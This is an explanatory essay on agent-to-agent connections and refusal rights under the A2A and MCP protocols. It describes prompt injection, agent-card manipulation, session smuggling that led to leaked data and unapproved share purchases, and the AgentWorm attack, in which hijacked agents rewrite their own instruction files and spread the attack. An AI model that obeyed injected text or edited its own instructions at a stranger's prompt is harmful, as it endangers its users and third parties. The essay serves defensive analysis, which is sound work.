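# Should AI agents be able to refuse connections from less trustworthy agents?

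## What it means for one AI agent to connect to another, or refuse

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by using tools, reading outside content and sending messages. Most agents run on large language models, and many do one kind of job, such as booking travel or handling loans. When a request falls outside that job, an agent may need help from another company's agent. Technology companies have published open protocols for such connections. Google's A2A (Agent2Agent) lets agents find each other and delegate tasks, while Anthropic's MCP (Model Context Protocol) connects a model to tools and data sources. An agent that accepts these connections also accepts text from unknown sources, which can take control of its language model. Companies and regulators therefore have to decide whether an agent, or the people responsible for it, may refuse a connection, and on what grounds.

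Suppose a traveller, Maria, asks an AI travel agent run by a booking company to find her a room in Lisbon for four nights. While comparing rooms, the agent receives a message from another agent it has never dealt with, which presents itself as the reservations assistant of a small hotel. This second agent offers a room below the going rate and asks for Maria's dates, her phone number and a deposit.

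Maria and the booking company are both the travel agent's principals, meaning the people or organisations an agent acts for and takes instructions from. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on the model, and users. The hotel's agent is a peer agent, one that sends messages or tasks without being a principal. In Anthropic's example, Claude negotiates for one person with another AI that acts for someone else. Claude should be courteous if the other agent is, but it need not follow that agent's instructions and can treat it with suspicion once it shows ill intent.

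OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the corresponding document for that company's models, defines a tool as a program the model can call to do a specific task, such as fetching a web page. If the hotel offered a plain booking interface, the travel agent would send dates and get back a price, whereas the hotel's agent can also haggle, ask questions and propose a different week. This difference matters less for security, because a tool's result and a peer's message both reach the model as text. The *Model Spec* gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority by default. The model should ignore instructions in them unless someone with authority has delegated it to them, but getting a model to do this every time is hard.

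### Why a message can hijack its reader

Programmers solved a version of this problem for databases. They write a query with empty slots, and the database treats whatever a customer types into a slot as data, never as a command. A language model has no such slots, David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. The travel agent's software joins the booking company's instructions, Maria's request and the hotel's message into a single sequence, and the same layers of the network process all of it, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains.

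Developers use tags to mark which text came from the user and which from a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether those tags determine how a model represents the text internally. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as the user's words, so style affected the score more than the tags did. This was a case study on one open model, gpt-oss-20b, but the pattern held in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak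 data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. An agent may therefore treat a message from the hotel as Maria's if it reads like one of her notes.

That weakness makes prompt injection possible. An attacker places instructions in text that a model reads, and the model follows them. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to override the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, a third party hides the instructions in an email, a web page or a tool's output. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that an indirect attacker needs no access to the channel between user and agent, only the ability to leave content where the agent will look. The attack would be even easier for a hostile hotel agent, because it can write to the travel agent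 whenever it likes and, if one message fails, rephrase it and try again.

Recent models resist these attacks much better than older ones. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark of indirect injections that gives the attacker up to 15 attempts per scenario. OpenAI (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% on this benchmark against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports 1.0%. The Decoder cites a test of Claude Opus 5 in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

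Attackers who adapt do better than these fixed collections of attacks suggest. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 scenarios, and in 18 when Anthropic turned on extra checks for injected text. Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely know their target so well and risk detection when they retry. That caveat fits someone who plants a malicious web page better than it fits a peer agent with a standing connection, which may have more chances to learn about its target and try again. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, still advised against deploying any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

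### Five places to refuse

A connection between agents has five steps, and refusing means something different at each. Much of the groundwork comes from *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2025), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards.

1. Discovery: one agent learns that another exists and what it offers. The booking company can refuse here by staying out of public directories, or by ignoring agents that it has not listed. Rosenberg and Jennings expect discovery to matter little between companies, because they assume that two agents need an established security relationship before they talk at all. The Lisbon hotel has none, so on their assumption the conversation never starts.
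2. Authentication: software checks who the sender is. Refusing means turning away anyone without valid credentials, and ordinary code can do that before the model has read a word. A verified name does not make the message safe. The hotel may be exactly who it claims to be while somebody else has hijacked its agent.
3. Accepting a task: the hotel's agent asks the travel agent to do something, such as confirm a reservation. The travel agent can decline, or agree and break off later. Rosenberg and Jennings want protocols to let the "invoking" agent, the one that brought the other into the conversation, end the exchange on its own or at the user's request. In Maria's case the stranger made the first move, so the receiving side needs the same power.
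4. Reading content: the hotel's text enters the model's input, and an injection can take effect. Refusing here means discarding the message, or letting software pass on only a few fixed fields, such as price and dates.
5. Acting on it: the travel agent pays the deposit or sends the phone number. Refusing means blocking the action or asking Maria first. Rosenberg and Jennings want an ordinary program to collect that confirmation, outside the language model. They are guarding mainly against honest mistakes, but the same design would stop a hijacked model from approving its own payment.

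In practice, steps three and four usually happen together, because a model cannot judge a task without reading it. Even if the model then declines the request, it has already taken the risk of reading it. Only a person or ordinary software can refuse before the model reads the request.

### How much to accept, and who decides

Refusal also comes in degrees. Under full refusal, nothing the hotel's agent sends reaches the travel agent's model. Under full acceptance, its messages can lead to anything the travel agent can do for Maria, including payment. A limited connection falls between the two: the travel agent accepts the messages but restricts what they can cause. It might read the offer and show it to Maria but have no access to her card or inbox while it does so. To set the limit, David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of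 that party. The hotel has no right to read Maria's email, so the travel agent should not be able to read it while processing the hotel's message.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion by comparing an agent to a customer-service clerk. Customers will sometimes fool the clerk, so the employer caps the refunds the clerk can give. Such limits don't prevent bad advice, though. In one example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a hidden instruction in an apartment listing gets the AI to recommend that apartment over better ones. A hotel agent with no access to anything could still say something that puts its hotel at the top of Maria's list.

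Four parties could refuse a connection. One is the model itself, if its developer has trained it to. OpenAI tested models on a browsing task with a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests for private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none, though Astra still engaged with the board in 27%. OpenAI cautions in the same document that a clean result in one test does not establish good behaviour in other settings. A refusal by the model also depends on its judgment about which instructions to follow, and prompt injection attacks that judgment.

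The user can refuse through settings and confirmations. ChatGPT's agent, for instance, pauses before it completes a purchase, and users of OpenAI's Atlas browser can have the agent work without being logged in to any site. The operator, here the booking company, can keep a list of approved senders. The documentation for OpenClaw, an agent program that people can message through chat, recommends such lists. The platform, meaning the company whose marketplace, app or network carries the connection, can block a sender for everyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes agent security as a responsibility that developers, deployers and users share, but that does not settle who prevails when they disagree.

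A refusal right here is a rule-backed freedom to decline or limit a connection. It belongs to a principal, an operator or a platform, and the software only carries it out, so the AI doesn't need rights of its own. Anthropic uses the word "right" in this way when it asks Claude to respect operators' rights to make reasonable product decisions and users' right to decide matters within their own lives. Any operator has the technical ability to drop a message, but it needs a right to refuse when a law, a contract or a platform's terms would otherwise oblige it to connect.

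### Two ways to get it wrong

Whoever decides whether to connect can err by admitting a harmful sender or by shutting out a harmless one. To weigh these errors, let B be what Maria gains from an honest connection, L what she loses in a successful attack, and p the chance that the connection ends in one. She gains on average from connecting when (1 − p) × B is greater than p × L, which is the same as p < B / (B + L). Suppose, with invented figures, that the hotel would save her €80 and a hijacked agent could spend €2,000 on her card. Then she should connect only if p is below about 4%. Capping the agent's spending at €100 raises the threshold to 44%, because she would lose less in an attack, even though the hotel is no more trustworthy than before.

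The formula counts only Maria's money, but both errors harm other people too. OpenAI used an automated attacker against an AI agent that managed a vending machine in its office. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the agent offered an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents, a loss for whoever ran the machine. It also cancelled the order of another customer, who had no part in the exchange. Some injections even make the hijacked agent pass them on to other agents, whose owners never chose to connect to the original sender.

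When an agent refuses a connection it should have accepted, the hotel loses a guest and Maria pays more for her room, probably without ever learning why. The booking company may lose a commission, but nobody files an incident report. An operator that learns only from incidents will therefore tend to refuse too many connections. Operators tend to refuse too few when they don't have to pay for the harm their agents do to outsiders.

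The case for a right to refuse is that there is no reliable way to make reading another agent's messages safe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem and adds "if attainable". David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. Credentials and a clean record are weak evidence that an agent's next message is safe. An attacker needs to succeed only once and can choose when to try, and the person who connects may be unable to reverse a payment or take back a leaked passport number. On this view, nobody should have to take that risk for a stranger's convenience.

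One argument for open connection is that if agents deal only with partners their companies have already vetted, a small hotel has to go through whoever does the vetting, and Maria sees only the rooms on the approved list. This is quite likely to happen by default. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarising work by Chan and colleagues on shared infrastructure for agents, expects that without such infrastructure, connected agents will at first stay inside closed company networks. Refusing senders also protects an agent less than it appears to because, as OpenClaw warns its users, an agent that only its owner can message still reads hostile web pages and emails. A company that doesn't want to deal with a competitor can also use security as an excuse.

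Much of the disagreement is about how well limited connections work. If the booking company can let the hotel quote a price without giving it access to Maria's card and inbox, the company has little reason to refuse the connection. If the limits fail, or restrict the agent so much that it can't book anything, the company has to choose between connecting fully and refusing.

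## What the A2A and MCP protocols let an agent check and refuse

A2A and MCP let the booking company refuse a connection at many points, and neither protocol requires an agent to accept a stranger's task. But they provide much less evidence for deciding whether to refuse. Nearly all their checks concern who sent a message rather than how its text will affect the model that reads it.

### An A2A exchange from card to result

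Suppose Maria's travel agent looks for a hotel itself. In A2A's terms, her agent is the client, and the hotel's agent, which will do the work, is the server. In the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, as in many internet standards, "must" marks a requirement, "should" marks a recommendation that an implementer needs a good reason to ignore, and "may" marks an option.

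The travel agent (the client) starts by fetching the agent card of the hotel's agent (the server). This file describes an A2A agent's identity, skills and login requirements, and every server must publish one. The client can find the card at a standard address on the server's domain, in a registry, or in a list made by the client's operator. The server may sign the card, and the client should verify at least one signature before trusting the card. The client does this by removing the signature field, putting the rest into a standard form so that cards with the same content always produce the same bytes, and checking the signature with the signer's public key, which it fetches. If the signature is valid, nobody has altered the card since the holder of that key signed it.

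The client still has to know whose key it is. A signature may come with a web address for the key, so an impostor can sign a false card with its own key and link to that key. The check protects Maria only if the travel agent already knows which key or address belongs to the hotel, and keeping a store of trusted keys is optional too. Unlike an encrypted connection, a signature lets a client with such a store verify a card even after someone has saved it or passed it through a registry, according to the documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents.

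In production, both sides must encrypt the connection, and the client should check the server's certificate, which ties the connection to a domain name. The client then logs in by whichever method the card names. It has to get its credentials outside the protocol, so two companies that have never dealt with each other need to arrange this first. The server must authenticate every request according to the requirements it has declared, but the card's field for those requirements is optional, and a server that leaves it empty can accept anonymous callers. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) accordingly describes authentication in A2A as optional.

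The server must check a caller's permissions on every operation, even after the caller has logged in, but each operator writes its own rules. An operator may show logged-in callers a longer card with extra skills, or set different rate limits for different classes of user. It could use these options to build trust tiers, each a class of senders with the same permissions. But A2A has no shared definition of a tier, so a hotel's standing with one booking company doesn't carry over to another.

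Only after all this does the client send its task. The server can turn it down in several ways:

| Reason | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or invalid credentials | Authentication error | Required |
| The caller lacks permission | Authorisation error, or "not found" to avoid revealing that something exists | Required |
| Malformed input | Validation error | Required |
| Unsupported protocol version, or no support for an extension the server insists on | Version or extension error | Required |
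| Too many requests | Rate-limit error | Recommended |
| The server can't or won't do the task | The task's state becomes "rejected" | The server's choice |

Ordinary code can handle every row but the last. "Rejected" is the broadest refusal. The server can use it at the start of a task or partway through without giving a reason, and the task then accepts no further messages. The same caller can still open a new task immediately, so an operator that wants to keep that caller out has to block it at login.

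The client has weaker ways to back out. It can ask the server to cancel a task, but the attempt may fail, and the hotel keeps Maria's phone number either way. The server can also pause a task to ask for authorisation, for example to call another agent, and the client can reject or negotiate the request. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity tools for agents, points out that if the client agrees, the A2A specification explicitly leaves undefined what the permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it.

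In the original story the hotel's agent wrote first, so the travel agent has even less information about it. The hotel's agent is the client, and only servers have to publish cards. The travel agent gets only the credentials it required in its own card. A2A also gives every message from client to server the role "user". If the travel agent's software copies that label into the model's input, the hotel's text is marked as though Maria had written it.

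Better labels would help somewhat. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) tested three agent programs with five language models and found that marking untrusted content by its source made the models markedly better at recognising malicious text. But Ye and colleagues found that style can outweigh tags, so an operator shouldn't rely on labels alone.

### The same steps in MCP

In MCP, a person or company adds a server to an application, and the application's client then calls the server's tools. An unknown server can't initiate contact, so the simplest way to refuse a server is not to add it. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP servers as subordinate tool providers under the application's full control.

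The current revision of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, so the protocol's defaults affect many agents. As in A2A, a server doesn't have to require a login. If it does require one, it directs the client to an authorisation service, which issues a token that the client sends with its requests.

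Since June 2025, MCP has required clients to name the server they want a token for, to keep malicious servers from obtaining access tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A token meant for the hotel's server should not work at Maria's bank. Descope, which sells login software, found that the 2026 revision left authorisation mostly unchanged, with six additions that formalise what mature servers already did.

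The bigger change is that MCP no longer has sessions. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that needs to remember something between calls issues a handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. Servers also must no longer vary their list of tools from one connection to another. A company that has reviewed a server's tools therefore has more reason to expect its agent to see the same ones, although the server's operator can still change the list for everyone, and a dishonest operator can ignore the rule. Because models usually fill in tool arguments, a hijacked model could submit somebody else's handle, so the server has to confirm that the caller owns it.

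Each tool comes with a description written by whoever runs the server, and the application puts these descriptions into the model's input so that the model can choose among the tools. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) note in *SoK* that MCP's guidance is to distrust them by default. In their summary of several vendors' documents, tool descriptions have no authority over the model, like web pages and messages from other agents. The guidance addresses a known attack in which a server's operator hides instructions in a description. Han explains that the model reads these instructions without the user seeing them, and that they reappear in every later session with that server.

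Following the warning is awkward because the model relies on the description to know what the tool does. In practice, the application has to restrict untrusted tools from outside the model. It can hide a tool, ask the user before a call, or discard a result before the model sees it. The application has to decide for itself when to do this, because a valid login doesn't indicate that a restriction is needed.

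### What valid credentials let through

Login controls did not stop AgentWorm, a self-copying attack that researchers tested on OpenClaw agents, because a hijacked agent keeps its credentials. An agent that has not been hijacked can also send harmful text under its own name.

In A2A, a provider can use its card to manipulate the agents that read it. To choose a provider, the travel agent's software puts each card's name, description and skills into its model's input, so a stranger's text reaches the model during discovery, before the travel agent has logged in anywhere or sent a task. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort the possible manipulations into ten kinds, any of which can appear in a correctly signed card. Some are ordinary prompt injections. Others contain no instructions, such as an invented accuracy figure that makes a provider look better than its rivals, or a set of skills that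 are dangerous only in combination.

The same researchers probed 36.1 million internet domains for public agent cards and found 310. However, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes growing use by businesses, so most A2A traffic probably runs inside company networks or between partners that already have each other's addresses, roughly as Gilbert + Tobin expected. As a result, evidence on how strangers' agents behave towards each other comes mainly from laboratories.

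SecCard, a proposed defence, checks an agent card's format, scans it for suspicious wording and then has a language model judge the text, all before the card reaches the receiving agent. On a set of 660 cards built from real ones, the best judge caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless cards. Results depended heavily on the model used as the judge. On 260 synthetic cards, the worst of nine judges caught 25.8% of the attacks and the best caught 92.3%.

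Even with the best result, most of the agents the filter refused would be harmless if one card in a hundred were hostile. Out of 10,000 cards, it would stop 97 hostile ones, miss three and turn away about 168 harmless ones. An operator could send flagged cards to a person instead of rejecting them. The judge is also a model reading a stranger's text, and one of the ten manipulations targets such judges.

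Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A2ASecBench*, also tested the later steps. They took the A2A project's official sample system, in which a host agent passes a user's requests to three remote agents, and adapted it to travel, healthcare and finance. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. They tried six attacks, then repeated four of them with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a commercial-grade filter, between the user and the application. The table gives attack success rates, with ranges across the three fields.

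| Attack | What happens | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing | Lookalike cards draw tasks away from the real agent | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | An agent has abilities missing from its card | 100% | Not tested |
| Half-open task flooding | A caller leaves many tasks waiting for input | 100% | 85–91% |
| Cycle overflow | Subtasks wait on each other in a loop | 100% | 66–73% |
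| Request forgery | A caller gets an agent to fetch private internal data | 100% | 23–48% |
| Script injection | An agent returns a document with hidden code in it | 100% | 91–94% |

Some of these numbers are less informative than they look. In the spoofing test, a model had to pick the one genuine card out of 11. Five models failed 82–83% of the time on average, only slightly better than the 91% expected from random guessing. I would be surprised if anyone could do much better from a card's wording, but a signature from a known key would identify the genuine one. Cloaking counted as a success whenever the system failed to notice the hidden abilities, and the sample system doesn't seem to have had any way to notice them. Cloaking still cut the healthcare system's score on ordinary tasks from 0.872 to 0.595. Script injection counted as a success as soon as the document reached the client agent,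 whether or not the code ran.

The sample system is a demonstration, and a company handling payments would presumably add protections. A newer model wouldn't necessarily help, because flooding exhausts a server's capacity even if the model is hard to fool. Li and colleagues also got success rates of 98–100% with all six attack patterns on ANP, another agent protocol, so the weaknesses aren't unique to A2A.

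A hostile agent can also behave well at first. An A2A server may pause a task to ask for more input, and the protocol doesn't limit how often it does so. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in 2025 how a malicious server could exploit this. In its demonstrations, a financial assistant consulted a remote research agent, which slipped extra requests into the conversation over several turns. The assistant revealed details of its set-up and its user's conversation in one demonstration, and bought shares without the user's approval in another. Unit 42 called the technique "agent session smuggling" and didn't attribute it to a flaw in A2A. The client had opened the session and chosen the agent that sent the messages.

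A decision to connect, made at the start, becomes less reliable as the conversation gets longer. Suppose each message has an independent 1% chance of hijacking the travel agent. After four messages the total risk is about 4%, the level at which Maria, in the earlier example, should no longer have connected. After 20 it is about 18%. A real attacker learns from each reply, so the risk could well grow faster than that. An operator that uses this kind of estimate has to cap the number of turns or reconsider the decision as the conversation goes on.

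The travel agent uses both protocols, which gives attackers another opening. It receives the hotel's text through A2A and reaches Maria's inbox and card through MCP. Han summarises research on "protocol pivoting", in which an attacker gets in through one protocol and gains capabilities in another with different trust assumptions. Han also cites Kim and colleagues, who found that an outside agent could get an internal MCP tool to perform sensitive operations without violating either protocol or gaining extra privileges.

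The travel agent can verify the hotel, and the payment tool can verify the travel agent, but the payment tool still can't detect that the hotel's text prompted the payment. David C's advice to drop the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text would stop the hotel from triggering a payment this way. However, the travel agent's own software has to track whose text led to which call, because neither login passes that information on.

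### Does A2A, like HTTPS, leave security to others?

A defender of A2A can reply that none of this is the protocol's job. HTTPS encrypts a connection and confirms a website's domain name, but it isn't expected to detect whether the site is a scam. The A2A specification similarly treats agents as standard business applications, relies on established web security and leaves permission rules to each implementer. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* also attributes the risks to how companies implement and use the protocol.

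No protocol can guarantee that a message won't mislead the model that reads it. Operators can defend against several of the A2ASecBench attacks on their own with ordinary measures, such as capping the number of waiting tasks, limiting loops and blocking requests for internal addresses. The A2A specification already recommends rate limits.

But if the reply is right, an implementer that follows all of the specification's advice should be safe from attacks that use only the protocol's own rules. Lotfi and colleagues tested this. They used language models, with human checks, to turn the specification into 929 formal statements, then used these to build a map of 37 states an exchange can be in and 76 moves between them. They then searched for sequences of permitted moves that defeat a security goal stated in the specification. In their analysis, every party, including the attacker, obeys each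 "must" and "should" and turns on every optional safeguard, including card signing.

They found 11 weaknesses that survive these conditions. The search was imperfect, since expert review upheld only 73.3% of what it reported, but the 11 are the ones that passed. They describe these three in most detail:

- **Shared conversations.** A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier, and no rule ties that identifier to the client that started the conversation. Another logged-in client could add tasks to it and read what has built up there. This finding is open to some dispute, because the specification does require servers to restrict "tasks and other resources" to callers with access, and a careful implementer would apply that to contexts. An operator can fix the problem alone in any case.
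- **Lost identity.** Each login covers one hop. If the travel agent delegates to the hotel's agent, which delegates to a payment agent, the payment agent can't verify that Maria's request started the chain, and a dishonest agent in the middle can collect credentials that pass through it. The booking company can't repair this by itself, because every agent in the chain would have to pass on proof of origin in a form that the others can check.
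- **Unproven skills.** Everything a card lists under skills is the publisher's own claim. A rogue agent can advertise an ability it lacks, receive confidential data along with the task and return invented results, all without causing a protocol error. Proof of ability would need a common format too, and somebody whom both sides trust to vouch for it.

The reply therefore applies only to problems that one operator can solve, not to those that need every party to follow the same rule. The maintainers also seem to consider it incomplete. Lotfi and colleagues reported the first two weaknesses to them, and A2A's steering committee is working with the researchers on changes to the specification.

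The comparison with HTTPS also makes A2A look more secure than it is. A web browser routinely checks a site's certificate and warns the user if something is wrong, whereas an A2A client only "should" check the certificate, and the card may have no signature to verify. Li and colleagues instead liken today's A2A to HTTP, the older and weaker standard. They want a secure version with verifiable cards, identities backed by a registry and proof of capabilities, which would strengthen A2A as HTTPS strengthened HTTP.

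HTTPS isn't enough to protect web users, so browsers also enforce a rule called the same-origin policy, which generally stops a script on one site from reading data on another. If Maria opens a hostile page in one tab while her bank is open in another, the page can't read her balance, even if it has a valid certificate. A2A and MCP have no equivalent rule, so the hotel's message and the contents of Maria's inbox can end up in the same model's input. The booking company can build that separation into its own agent, but the hotel has no standard way to check for it when deciding whether to send a guest's details in return.

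## AgentWorm, a self-copying attack tested on OpenClaw agents

A hotel's message that can take over the travel agent endangers Maria, and if it can also make the agent repeat the message, it endangers everyone the agent writes to. An injection that spreads this way is a self-propagating attack. Researchers have tested one, AgentWorm, in unusual detail. Their results suggest that refusing connections slows such an attack but rarely ends it unless operators also clean up infected agents quickly. A setting that keeps an agent from rewriting its own instructions stopped AgentWorm completely, but the researchers found no operator who had turned it on.

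### From Morris II to OpenClaw

AgentWorm's forerunner was Morris II, which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built in 2024 and named after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. It targeted email assistants that automatically store incoming messages and look up old ones when drafting new mail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack text with three parts: one gets the model to obey, one gets it to copy the text into its output, and one does the harm. An assistant that retrieved the stored message would put the attack into its next email, along with private details from the victim's mail. In a test with 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees, about one in five of the emails generated under one configuration compromised a new assistant. Nobody has reported Morris II spreading on public email systems.

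To spread, a self-copying attack also has to stay somewhere that agents will read again. *Prompt Infection* (2024) simulated a community of agents that used importance scores to choose which memories to consult. The number of infected agents soon fell to zero unless the attack manipulated the scoring model into giving it a high score.

OpenClaw, the agent program that people message through chat, provides such a place. It keeps its standing instructions in a text file, which it loads into the model's input at the start of every session and can edit itself. It can also install "skills", packages of instructions for new tasks, from a public marketplace. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that by May 2026, five months after its first code appeared, OpenClaw was the sixth most-starred project on the code-sharing site GitHub. To be useful, it needs its owner's files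 and account credentials, and it typically runs with all the privileges its owner has on the computer, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026).

### Persistence, execution and propagation

AgentWorm, which its creators first released under the name ClawWorm, works in three phases.

1. **Persistence.** A message persuades the agent to add some lines to its own instruction file. If the agent hesitates, the infected sender answers its questions or tries again with a different approach. This involves no flaw in the code. The model simply concludes that the change is a legitimate update.
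2. **Execution.** At the next restart, OpenClaw loads the edited file as trusted instructions, and the model carries out the added ones. The researchers tried three payloads: collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources, and fetching further orders from a website the attacker controls. With the third, the attacker can change the orders later without infecting anyone again.
3. **Propagation.** The added lines also make the agent include the attack in what it sends to others. To the model this is a routine duty, since its own instruction file demands it.

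The researchers ran several copies of OpenClaw on one computer. Each copy had its own files, and the copies were linked only by a simulated chat channel. The researchers infected the first agent by script and left the rest to the agents. The attack travelled by one of three routes: a web page, a skill, or a direct message containing the whole text. The researchers ran 50 trials of each combination of three routes, three payloads and five models, for a total of 2,250. Each trial allowed up to three attempts of up to eight conversational turns and counted as a success only if all three phases worked.

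| Model | First attempt | Up to three attempts | Persisted | Executed | Propagated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 96% | 89% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 92% | 85% | 89% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 64% | 61% | 63% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 66% | 62% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 65% | 48% | 55% |
| Average | 46% | 63% | 77% | 69% | 73% |

Retries nearly doubled the success rate against Kimi, the most resistant model, which favours a peer agent that can keep writing.

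The attack's success also depended heavily on the route. It succeeded in 82% of trials through skill packages, 55% through direct messages and 51% through web pages. The gap between skills and direct messages was wider for GLM-5, at 90% and 39%. An operator could refuse every message from other agents and still leave the most successful route open.

The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. The average chain reached 4.8 hops by skill, 4.1 by web page and 3.0 by direct message. With direct messages, each infected model had to write out the attack again, and the wording grew vaguer and less commanding as it spread. Skills and web pages stay the same however many agents pass on the link, but both depend on a file in one place, which a marketplace or web host could take down.

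None of the agents recovered on its own. In each of 90 further trials, the added lines were still in the instruction file after five restarts.

Self-copying attacks have also worked on other agent programs. The researchers adapted AgentWorm to Hermes Agent, a separate program with a scanner that checks skills before installation. The scanner blocked the original payloads in every attempt, but reworded versions got past it, and the attack succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the same model and route on OpenClaw. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), an independent study, found multi-hop spread in three open-source agent programs that it doesn't name.

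### What stopped the spread

The researchers tested defences on four of the five models, leaving out Nemotron. Without defences, the attack succeeded against these four in 65% of trials.

| Defence | Persisted | Executed | Propagated | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Strongest prompt rules | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 37% |
| Command restrictions | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
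| Sandboxing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Prompt rules are warnings that an operator writes into the agent's instructions. The rules tested came from templates that OpenClaw users share. General advice to be careful cut the attack's success rate to 55%, and adding a rule to treat outside content as data cut it to 53%. The strongest version also barred the agent from changing its own files at the request of a message, web page or skill. This cut the rate to 37%, which is still far from safe. In the failures, the model often read the rule and the attack from the same trusted file, gave them equal weight, and followed whichever had the more concrete steps.

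Command restrictions limit which programs the agent can run on the computer. They blocked every payload but hardly affected the spread, because OpenClaw edits files through a different tool, so the overall score of 0% is misleading. If the booking company used this defence, its travel agent could keep infecting hotels' agents without visibly harming Maria or the company, and the company would have little reason to investigate. A limited connection has to restrict what the agent sends to others as well as what it does on its own computer.

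Sandboxing runs the agent's tools inside a sealed-off environment. The model could still decide to edit its instruction file, but the edit never reached the real file, so the later phases of the attack could not proceed. This result follows from the sandbox's design and doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

The sandbox's protection depends on its settings. OpenClaw's documentation describes three levels of access from the sandbox to the agent's own workspace: none (the default), read-only, and read-write. With read-write access, an edit to the instruction file could presumably succeed again. Read-only access disables the agent's tools for writing and editing files, which is a drawback for an owner who wants it to keep notes. As a compromise, the owner can sandbox only the sessions that come from groups and channels and leave the main session outside the sandbox. That is close to a limited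 connection, in which other people's agents can talk to this one but their text can't make lasting changes to it.

The experiment measured spread in a new channel after the infection had taken hold, so it doesn't rule out an attack that sends out a copy in the same conversation, before any restart. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* proposes a narrower restriction that would leave the agent more useful, sealing only the instruction files and reducing the agent's powers after it has read outside content. Sealing those files would block the step AgentWorm relies on, but an agent has to be able to write to its memory, so an attack stored there would need other protection.

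### Why a login did not help

In April 2026 the researchers collected all 104 OpenClaw settings files they could find through GitHub's public index. Thirty-six were backups of settings that people had used. Of these, 29 required a login at the gateway, the part of OpenClaw that receives requests, but none had sandboxing or command restrictions. Among 14 files from active deployments, two required a login and none had either of the other protections.

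People who publish their settings may be less careful than others, and a true rate of almost 10% could still produce zero out of 36. But low use would be expected, since OpenClaw's settings reference still lists sandboxing as off by default. Stricter settings also take effort. One user complained that approving the agent's commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day, and went back to a less strict setting.

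Most of the people behind those 36 backups had evidently thought about security, but had chosen a protection that AgentWorm bypasses. Suppose the booking company lets in only ten partner hotels, each with its own login. One hotel's agent reads a hostile web page and becomes infected. It still has its login, so the gateway correctly identifies it and admits its next message. If the travel agent then becomes infected too, it can use its own valid logins to connect to the other nine hotels. The company's approvals were reasonable when it made them, but they don't account for the infection.

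A login still helps against the first infection because it stops strangers from messaging the travel agent directly. An attacker without credentials has to plant a web page or a skill and wait for an agent to load it. The login helps less once an approved partner is infected.

OpenClaw's other controls also mostly filter messages by sender. For direct messages, it offers pairing, a list of approved senders, open access or no access. According to OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection*, it accepts messages from other bots on Discord, Slack and Mattermost by default, subject to the usual access rules. An operator can switch this off so that other bots' messages no longer prompt the agent to act. A separate guard limits rapid exchanges between two bots, but slower ones can continue, and one successful exchange is enough for a worm to spread.

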